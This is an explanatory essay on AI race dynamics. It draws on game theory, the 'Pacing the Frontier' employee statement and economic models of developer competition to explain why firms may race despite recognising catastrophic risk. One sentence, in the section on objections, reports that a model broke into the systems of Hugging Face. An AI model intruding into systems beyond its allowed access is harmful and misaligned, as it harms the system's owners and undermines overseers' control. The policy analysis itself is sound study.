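# Why competition between AI developers could defeat coordination even when the risk is recognised

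## What the argument claims

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Some of these companies' leaders have warned for years that AI could do great harm. In 2023, TIME reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk were saying that development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In the years between, their companies built more capable models.

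Competition may lead each AI developer to speed up, or take more risk, because it expects its rivals to do so. Researchers call this pattern race dynamics. The way out would be coordination, in which developers or states limit their own conduct on the understanding that others do the same. Well before the current alarm, researchers argued that competition can defeat coordination even when everyone involved sees the danger and is sincere about it. The argument has the following premises.

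1. Advanced AI carries a serious risk, and haste makes the risk larger.
2. Developers recognise this, and each would rather that all of them slowed down than that all of them raced.
3. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and removes only part of the risk, because the rivals carry on.
4. Each developer expects its rivals to carry on.
5. No developer has a dependable way to bind its rivals or to check what they are doing.
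6. Therefore each developer carries on, although all of them would prefer mutual restraint.

Someone could agree that AI is dangerous and still reject the conclusion. They might think a slower developer loses very little, or rivals would slow down too if somebody went first.

Recognising the risk, wanting to slow down, and being able to slow down while rivals continue are three different things. An engineer may believe that AI could one day escape human control and still see no reason to slow down this year. A chief executive may want the whole industry to slow down but refuse to go first. Any company can stop a training run, but the argument is that it may be unable to do so without losing customers, staff and influence over how the technology turns out, and that stopping may not make the world much safer if a less careful rival takes its place.

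### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The best evidence that people inside the industry recognise the risk is "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement of 28 July 2026, reprinted in full in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, start by noting that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. This is known as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable AI systems, in the full form without human involvement. The signatories see a real risk that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control them, and they think society may need the option to buy time. But they say that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and that the tools for slowing the whole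 frontier together do not yet exist.

The signatories' one request is that the US government support an international effort to build such tools, to make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. It need not mean a halt, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories called for neither a stop nor a pause.

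The number of signatures grew from 1,134 on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) to 1,224 a day later (thezvi), and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories include Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Fortune (2026) noted that these companies normally compete fiercely. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the effort. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, though OpenAI, quoted by CNA, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

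Support was uneven across companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the first day's list, in which Anthropic accounts for 533 of the 1,134 signatures, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. thezvi noted that Musk's AI company was conspicuously absent. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, divided slightly later counts by each company's LinkedIn head count and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. These percentages are hard to interpret, since LinkedIn's totals include every kind of employee and a missing signature may mean only that someone had not heard of the statement. Recognition of the risk is clearly common, at least among senior research staff.

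Signing also required little of the signatories, who asked a government to prepare something but did not promise to slow down. So the statement is good evidence that many insiders see the risk and believe that competition stops them from acting alone, but much weaker evidence that they would give anything up.

Seventy signatories left public comments, which show that they could sign without agreeing on much. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a deadly race, that no individual actor is willing to stop alone, and that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. His colleague Micah Carroll thought that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might become urgent soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the present pace is dangerous and wanted only the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google expects deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult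 and possibly harmful, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. In the terms used above, all five recognise a risk, but only Gao and perhaps Carroll clearly want a slowdown.

Some people outside the companies found the statement too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, criticised its evasions clause by clause, and thezvi, who endorsed the text, agreed with part of the complaint. Some legislators have also gone further than the signatories. In a September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the companies to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably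 the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

### Where the argument comes from

Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, gave an early version of this argument in *AI Governance* (2018), before the alarm of 2026. He defined a technology race by the large gains that come from relative advantage. In such a race, each side has strong reason to trade away other things it values, such as safety and transparency, for a better chance of being ahead. Dafoe worried that deploying very powerful systems safely may require a high degree of caution, while large returns to the first mover press everyone towards "a sub-optimal level of caution".

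Dafoe did not conclude that agreement was hopeless. He offered six conjectures about when states would be likelier to cooperate over AI:

- the parties all see great risk in failing to cooperate, or great gain in cooperating;
- they otherwise trust each other;
- they agree on what compliance would consist of;
- they can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly;
- a party that keeps the agreement loses little if another breaks it;
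- the temptation to break it is otherwise low.

He thought AI compared badly with other fields on agreed terms, verification, exposure to cheating and temptation. He was more hopeful about a shared perception of danger and, writing in 2018, about relations between China and the West. Recognition of the risk is therefore one of six conditions that favour coordination, and it could be met while most of the others were not.

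Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, applied the argument to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Suppose that every company values coming first above coming second, second above third, and so on. If one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut too. Once all have cut, they hold roughly the places they would have held anyway, but their systems are more dangerous.

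Economists call this a collective-action problem, a situation in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. The usual textbook definition requires that each party do better by defecting than by holding back, whatever the others do. In a footnote, Askell and colleagues deliberately loosen this to require only that each party do better by defecting *given what it expects others to do*. The worked example below shows why this change matters.

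"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely: developers trust each other highly, they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, a company loses little if it cooperates while others do not, a company gains little by exploiting the cooperation of others, and they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates. Cooperating, in the paper's sense, means keeping investment in safety at an acceptable level, and companies that do so can still compete over everything else.

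Askell and colleagues presented their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They conceded that this advantage may not exist, since a late entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also argued that drug companies, which care a great deal about time to market, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market make them pay for much of the harm their failures cause. If that is right, whether companies race to the bottom depends on their industry's rules as well as on competition.

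### A worked example

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows what must be true for the argument to hold. Two developers compete to be first to a prize worth 100, and each chooses either to be careful or to race. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time. Racing also raises the chance of a disaster, which would leave both with nothing. A developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times the chance of no disaster, times 100. A lone racer facing a 15% chance of disaster can therefore expect 0.8 × 0.85 × 100 = 68.

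| What the two do | Disaster risk, milder version | Payoffs, milder version | Disaster risk, graver version | Payoffs, graver version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 5% | 47.5 each | 5% | 47.5 each |
| One races | 15% | 68 to the racer, 17 to the careful one | 50% | 40 to the racer, 10 to the careful one |
| Both race | 20% | 40 each | 60% | 20 each |

In the milder version, if the rival is careful, a developer gets 68 from racing and 47.5 from care. If the rival races, it gets 40 from racing and 17 from care. Racing is better in either case, so both developers race and get 40 each, though both would prefer mutual care, which would give them 47.5 each and a quarter of the disaster risk. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, is mutual racing.

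Both developers already know the odds exactly, so better information about the danger would change nothing. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, credits the general point to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who stressed that such dilemmas persist among people who fully understand the collective harm.

In the more dangerous version, the risk of disaster is 50% with one racer and 60% with two. Against a careful rival, care now yields 47.5 and racing yields 40. Against a racing rival, racing still yields more, 20 compared with 10. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side's best choice is to match the other. It has two equilibria, mutual care and mutual racing, and two developers who fully understand the danger can end up in either.

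Which outcome the developers reach depends on what each expects of the other. With these payoffs, a developer does better by being careful only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above 57%. At 50% it does better by racing, even though it would much prefer that nobody raced. This is why the footnote in Askell and colleagues matters. The textbook definition of a collective-action problem covers only the milder version, while their definition also covers the graver one whenever the developers expect the worst of each other.

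The five conditions for cooperation correspond to quantities in the game.

| Condition in Askell and colleagues | What it is in the game | Milder version | Graver version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains from cooperation | Payoff to each when both are careful | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Shared losses from defection | Payoff to each when both race | 40 | 20 |
| Small advantage from exploiting others | Gain from racing against a careful rival | +20.5 | −7.5 |
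| Small exposure to exploitation | Loss from being careful against a racing rival | 23 | 10 |
| Trust | Confidence in the rival's care that makes care worthwhile | No amount is enough | Above 57% |

Recognising a larger risk can therefore change the game without settling its outcome. How large the risk must be depends on the other numbers. In this example, a developer no longer gains by racing against a careful rival once a lone racer creates a disaster risk of about 41%. If the risk were 50% with one racer and above 80% with two, care would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and coordination would be unnecessary. Soares, in his critique of the statement, described experts as divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. His summary is rough and partisan, but a developer whose estimate fell in the lower range could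 be sincere about the danger and still face the prisoner's dilemma.

The outcome depends on how bad a disaster would be as well as how likely it is. The game treats a disaster as no worse for a developer than losing the race, since both have a payoff of zero. A developer that expected to die in the disaster would consider it worse. If each side's loss from a disaster is more than 205 on the same scale, a little over twice the prize, even the lower odds of disaster produce an assurance game. Above 460, being careful is the better choice whatever the other side does. Two companies that agree on every probability can therefore be playing different games because they disagree about how bad a disaster would be.

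This difference matters because one unconvinced developer is enough to prevent coordination. If one developer believes the milder odds and the other the graver, the first will race whatever the other does. The second, if it knows this, will race too, since a payoff of 20 is better than 10. Both therefore have to recognise the risk, and each has to know that the other does. Two signatories of the July statement gave this as its purpose. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it would help to establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in the various laboratories, in China as well as the United States, see that all the others also want to slow down. That hope would be reasonable in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma this knowledge would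 achieve nothing, because each side would still do better by racing.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the more pessimistic of the two labels. That label may be correct, but the fact that companies are racing cannot establish it, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The two games differ in whether a developer would still race if it were sure that its rivals had stopped, and nobody has observed that case.

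### Strong and weak forms, and two objections

In its strong form, the argument is a prediction that coordination will fail. In a recent example, Dasdan lists five conditions that he considers jointly necessary and sufficient for what he calls a structural tragedy: there are several independent actors, their choices harm others, each does better by defecting whatever the rest do, the outcome is worse for all than cooperation, and there are serious barriers to enforcement. He finds all five in AI development and judges coordination there to be structurally harder than it was for nuclear weapons. His paper is preliminary and single-authored, and he wrote it with AI assistance and invites criticism. Its weak point is the condition that each actor always does better by defecting. That condition holds only in the milder version of the game, so anyone who thinks the risk is very high has a reason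 to doubt it.

The weak form is that developers may fully accept the danger and still race, unless something else changes what they gain or what they expect of each other. Coordination could still succeed with trust, inspection or law. The people who signed in July seem to hold the weak form and reject the strong one, since asking a government to help build tools for pacing would make no sense if pacing were bound to fail. The weak form is also much easier to support, because defending the strong form requires showing that every remedy will fall short.

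Some people reject even the weak form, arguing that companies can slow down whenever they choose and that competitive pressure is an excuse. Two Associated Press reporters, in the article that ABC News carried, agreed that the leading companies could in theory slow their work at any time, but listed obstacles including rivalry at home and with China, the pursuit of profit, planned share offerings and a White House unwilling to lose the American lead. Slowing down would therefore have drawbacks, but a company can choose to accept them. According to thezvi, Altman said that OpenAI had at least partly halted work after one of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The same writer argues that every leading company spends too little on safety even by its own selfish standards, so it could be somewhat more cautious without losing anything. If so, competition cannot fully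 explain why companies are not more cautious.

A warning from Askell and colleagues also supports the objection. They treated companies as if profit were their only motive, but said that they did not believe this and that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. An executive who repeatedly says that no company can slow down without falling behind gives rivals a reason to expect that he won't slow down, and in an assurance game that expectation leads them to keep racing too. The objection is strongest against claims that coordination is strictly impossible, and for pauses that are short or require little sacrifice. It is weaker where restraint would have to last for years and a competitor could overtake within months.

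Others object that slowing down would do more harm than good. If they are right, mutual restraint is no better than mutual racing, and competition is not preventing a better outcome. Askell and colleagues observe that some collective-action problems between companies are good for everyone else, such as a price war, which hurts the sellers but helps their customers. Several signatories of the July statement have related worries. Dawn Song of Meta called pacing heavy-handed and warned that a badly designed scheme could do more harm than good. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines observed that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Moore sees the difficulty as international, as does Alex Zhao of OpenAI, who thinks that American companies could coordinate with one another fairly easily and that an arms race with China is the larger threat. In a September 2026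 essay, Amodei replied that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage.

Much of this dispute depends on how much extra time would help safety research. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team at Google working on methods for overseeing advanced AI, calls the problem tractable and says that it needs more research and time. If he is right, even a modest delay could help a good deal. But if safety research advances mostly by studying more capable models, a delay would slow that research as well as the development of dangerous systems, and the case for mutual restraint would be weaker.

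## Why a developer that knows the risk may still race

In the earlier game, two developers each chose either to take care or to race. Real developers choose how careful to be, some are ahead of others, and there are more than two of them. Several researchers have built models with these features in which developers still know, or at least recognise, the chance of a disaster. Each developer in these models chooses only once, so the models leave out any restraint that might develop when rivals deal with each other repeatedly.

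### A leader with a narrow lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later papers most often build on. It was a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became a journal article in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The outcome then depends only on that team's level of safety. The winner's system works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

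A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, meaning how much it minds a rival's safe win. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, as the earlier game assumed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which adapts the model to companies, gives two reasons why a company's enmity might be low: the advantage of being first may be modest, or a disaster may threaten the wider economy it depends on.

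Suppose now that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's system is safe with probability *s*, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, so the runner-up expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake. To do this it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and since it then wins, it expects just under *s* − Δ.

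Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without making overtaking worthwhile. If its lead, Δ, is at least as large as *e*, it can choose complete safety.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.3, the runner-up would overtake, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.2 from overtaking and only 0.15 from holding back. At 0.2, both options are worth 0.1 to the runner-up, so it gains nothing by cutting safety further to overtake.

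Both teams judge the danger correctly. If both took complete precautions, the leader would still win, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 1, while the runner-up's would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Cutting corners therefore leaves both teams much worse off, which is the collective-action problem that Askell and colleagues described.

To compare different races, Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and a number µ with equal likelihood. A large µ means that skill largely decides the race and cutting corners adds little. Setting µ to 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

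| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The comparisons between these percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves. The percentages are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on the scale, in which a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

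Lower enmity makes every case safer, and Armstrong and colleagues thought people could reduce it by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. They thought people could do little about µ, which depends mostly on the technology.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When nobody knows any team's capability, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut makes a disaster more likely only if that team wins, which happens one time in *n* with *n* equally placed teams, so the added danger deters it less as *n* grows. Each team ends up with a safety level of µ/(*en*), so doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. Extra teams can then lower the risk slightly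 if skill matters a great deal. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows how it compares with its rivals. A team has a reason to take risks with safety if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and knows a rival is close. They considered total ignorance a fair description of AI research in 2013, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. That description fits 2026 less well, because anyone can run the same tests on the companies' released models. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement would need.

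### More firms, and a promise that pays

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competition through firms' budgets rather than as a direct contest between scores. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe (which the paper calls doom) but delays AGI.

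In this model, if more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of the total on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe. The older model usually gives the same result even though it treats the cost of safety differently, which makes the finding somewhat more credible.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that each firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, but firms keep racing. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A firm that leaves the race still suffers if someone else causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

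That would explain how executives could sincerely warn the public about AI while spending billions to build it. Bueno de Mesquita adds in the same article that companies may support regulation partly out of self-interest, because common limits would relieve the pressure on each of them to give up safety. The model helps rebut the charge that anyone who builds AI cannot really believe in the danger, because it shows that warning and racing are compatible. It does not show that any particular executive thinks this way.

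The critical number also affects whether extra resources make AGI safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When few firms compete, extra resources can also make AGI safer because the firms spend part of the increase on safety, but when many compete, they make it more dangerous. A policy that limits every firm's computing power could therefore raise the risk when there are few firms and lower it when there are many.

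In this model, a firm can sometimes benefit from binding itself to go slower. Its rivals respond by slowing down too, and everyone may end up better off. The commitment reduces the firm's chance of winning, but it also lowers the chance of a catastrophe, whoever wins. Whether the firm benefits depends on how bad it considers losing compared with a catastrophe.

In the Armstrong model example, the leader had a lead of 0.1, an enmity of 0.5 and an expected payoff of 0.2. If it commits to complete safety, the runner-up overtakes it with a safety level of almost 0.9. The former leader loses the race, but a safe win by its rival is worth 0.5 to it and is almost 90% likely, so its expected payoff more than doubles to about 0.45. If its enmity were 0.9, however, the commitment would lower its expected payoff from 0.11 to about 0.09.

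The runner-up has an even better reason to make such a promise. If it binds itself to complete safety, the leader has nothing to fear and can be completely safe too, which raises the runner-up's expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.5. The runner-up would gain nothing only if enmity were 1. This is less encouraging in practice, because a company in second place rarely thinks it is certain to stay there.

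All of these gains come from the rivals' response. A rival that does not believe the promise has no reason to change its behaviour, so the firm that made the promise may fall behind without making anyone safer.

### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a catastrophe, however large, would not frighten everyone into waiting. In Tan's model, two players can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize, worth *V*. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system is aligned, meaning that its goals are compatible with human welfare. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each player loses *D*, whichever of them deployed it.

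| | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Going first | π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* |
| Letting the rival go first | −(1 − π)*D* |
| Difference | π*V* − *I* |

The harm from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever π*V* is larger than *I*, however large *D* is. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. Holding back from AGI offers no such protection if the rival's system is just as likely to fail.

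Some illustrative numbers show the effect. Let the prize be worth 100, the chance of alignment 50% and the cost of deployment 10.

| | Catastrophe costs each player 100 | Catastrophe costs each player 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Going first | −10 | −460 |
| Letting the rival go first | −50 | −500 |
| Advantage of going first | 40 | 40 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

A player in this example prefers to go first once the prize is worth more than 20. To expect an actual gain from deploying, it would need a prize above 120 in the milder case and above 1,020 in the worse one. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, because within it each player deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. The range widens as the catastrophe gets worse. (The paper's formal statement of this subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but its own derivatives show the widening.)

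Tan concludes that a limited disaster that alerted everyone to the danger, which others call a warning shot, would not by itself change the incentive to race. It would raise the players' estimate of *D*, but *D* does not enter into the comparison. On this view, a warning shot would help only if it led governments or companies to change the payoffs.

A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it believes that its own system has a 50% chance of being aligned and the rival's only 30%. Its expected loss from letting the rival go first is then 70 in the milder case and 700 in the worse one, so the advantage of going first rises from 40 to 60 in the milder case and to 240 in the worse one. Tan calls this increase the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developer most worried about AI can have the strongest motive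 to race. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman, each of whom has justified taking part by pointing to worse alternatives. Two rivals can each believe they are the more careful one, even though at most one of them can be right.

The model's weak point is the last row of the table, where neither player deploys and both get 0. That is better than −10 and far better than −460, so a player that was sure its rival would wait would do the same. With these numbers, Tan's game is an assurance game. The catastrophe cancels out only when a player compares going first with letting its rival go first, so its size does matter to a player that thinks both might wait. In the model, waiting also gives safety research more time to raise the chance of alignment, which makes joint waiting even more attractive.

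Tan openly assumes that the rival will accelerate, on the grounds that the race is already under way. A two-player model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, published by RAND in 2025, starts before the race has begun. As Tan summarises it, mutual restraint becomes stable in that model once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to advance and face a common risk of disaster. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they find that endless racing is possible when the risk is low but not when it is high.

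So a larger danger can restrain a developer only if it is not certain that its rival will go ahead. Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. This conclusion does not follow in an assurance game, because changing what each side expects of the other could be enough. It would follow for a developer that gains from deploying first even when its rival waits, as Tan's players do at this moment if the prize is above the higher threshold.

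### Misjudged rivals and cheaper safety

Knowing how close a rival is can also affect how hard a developer races. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states that compete to deploy a powerful and dangerous military technology, each trading safety against performance in the race. When the states learn about each other's capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they find they are close.

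The Armstrong model contains both effects. With an enmity of 0.5, a known lead of 0.5 allows complete safety, while a known lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2. In the later paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that which effect is stronger overall depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. Public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is less risky in their model than each state knowing only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues assumed the most decisive race possible, in which the highest score always wins. Their warning about information may therefore apply only to races in which a small lead almost guarantees victory.

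Mistaken beliefs can be dangerous as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so create more risk than if it knew the truth. Their example is the race for the first atomic bomb. Allied physicists feared that Germany would get there first, and learned late in the war that the German project was far behind. An AI company that overestimates a competitor's secret progress could make the same mistake, and the competitor has little reason to correct it if the exaggeration helps to attract investors.

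A developer that learns it is far behind does not always become cautious either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state will use a new technology before anyone has learned how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the technology unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the state is capable, it may use the technology while still behind. Knowing that a rival is behind is therefore reassuring only if one also knows roughly how much that rival minds losing.

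In the Armstrong model, reducing how much precautions slow a team down has the same effect as raising µ, which always lowers the risk. But the teams in that model always settle at one level of safety for a given set of conditions. Where more than one outcome is possible, safer technology can change which one the developers reach.

Suppose, for example, that a technical advance in the earlier game lowers the risk of disaster when the developers race from 60% to 20%. Mutual care and mutual racing could each last at the higher risk, but only mutual racing could last at the lower one. If the developers were already racing, the advance makes disaster less likely. If they had been careful because racing was so dangerous, each now has a reason to race, and the risk rises from 5% to 20%. Similarly, a laggard that had stayed out because the technology was too risky might enter once somebody made it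 safer.

Safety research is still useful, since a company that is already racing does less harm with better precautions. But we cannot conclude that safer technology will make the race safer unless we know what kept the developers careful in the first place.

### The prize, the harm and the cost of caution

The models above mostly rely on some combination of three assumptions: the winner takes all or most of the prize, speed comes at the expense of safety, and a catastrophe harms the loser as much as the winner.

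Tan's result depends most on the prize. Suppose the player who comes second still gets 40% of a prize worth 100, the chance of alignment is 50%, and a catastrophe is worth −100. Going first and letting the rival go first are then both worth −30, so the motive to hurry disappears. If the two players would share the prize equally, no prize is large enough to create that motive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in anyone's self-interest and questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers.

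*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several good reasons to expect some advantage for whoever is first. A company with more users collects more data with which to improve its models. A company whose best model does much of its programming can build the next model faster than its competitors can. Customers who have built an AI system into their work find it expensive to switch. These advantages could be large without giving one company everything, and several companies now sell competing frontier models. The winner-take-all assumption is much easier to defend if recursive self-improvement can turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, but nobody knows whether it can.

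Speed and safety conflict partly because the people and computers testing one model could be building the next. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) claims that it is faster and easier to develop AGI without regard for safety than to develop safe AGI. This is plausible for precautions that matter only in rare disasters, but less so for the safety a product needs in order to work. A reader commenting on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the Armstrong paper, suggested that teams would need to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world.

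Companies also have customers, who may leave if a product fails them. A company that gains more business from a reputation for safety than it loses through delay has no reason to cut corners, and competition would then make products safer. Askell and colleagues made a similar point about drug companies. But customers can react only to failures they notice, and they may see no sign of a hidden flaw until it causes a disaster. If a company uses an advanced model internally to speed up its own research, that model has no customers who could leave.

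Choi and colleagues also show that competition can make firms too slow. In their model, two firms each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it and release it later. The firm that releases first gains a larger share of the market, but everyone then learns whether the technology is safe. If testing is poor and the firms' systems have similar flaws, each firm would like the other to take the risk of going first. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms at first release too early, then release too little, and finally release nothing in the first period. At that point, releasing nothing would also maximise their joint profit.

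High risk therefore stops these firms but not Tan's players, largely because of who bears the harm. In Choi and colleagues' model, each firm is legally liable for harm from its own product, and a firm that waits can learn from its rival's experience. They also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one bad period, which is reasonable for a faulty product but not for a system that has escaped human control.

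Tan's cancellation fails easily when the two players don't share the harm equally. In the example where the catastrophe causes a loss of 100, suppose that the player who lets its rival go first suffers only a fifth of the harm. It then expects to lose 10, the same as if it went first, so it has no reason to hurry. If the catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, escaping 8% of the harm is enough to remove that reason. So the larger the catastrophe, the more equally the players must share the harm for Tan's result to hold. Human extinction would meet that condition, but a cyberattack or a failed product usually would not, because lawsuits and lost business fall mainly on the company responsible. The argument that racing is unavoidable is therefore stronger for the worst disasters than for the accidents that companies are likely to face first.

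Beliefs about a race can also help cause it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of an AI race can be dangerous even if no race is under way. Choi and colleagues later found cases in which early release is only one of several possible equilibria, and they attribute those races to fear of missing out. Each firm releases early because it expects the other to, but if each expected the other to wait, both could. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

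The effect of such talk depends on the payoffs. Companies that would race even against a cautious rival will race whatever anyone says, and by 2026 their investors and engineers had far more than rhetoric to base their decisions on.

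## When rivals hold each other back without an enforcer

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. If both executives meant what they said, their companies are in an assurance game, in which each would pause if it were sure the other would too.

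An enforceable agreement would be one way to assure companies that their rivals will hold back too. But companies also watch and react to each other, which one-shot models leave out. A company that slows down can speed up again if its rival does not follow, and a company tempted to race can expect its rival to respond.

In September 2026, the economists Fudenberg and Koh asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two profit-maximising firms would keep AI development to a safe pace without government intervention.

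### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the September model, each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm that races for a year adds one unit to its capability. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in institutions' readiness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

Only the more capable firm affects the risk. There is no danger while its capability is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, at a yearly rate called the hazard, and it ends both firms' profits permanently. A pause removes the hazard only once the threshold catches up with that firm's capability.

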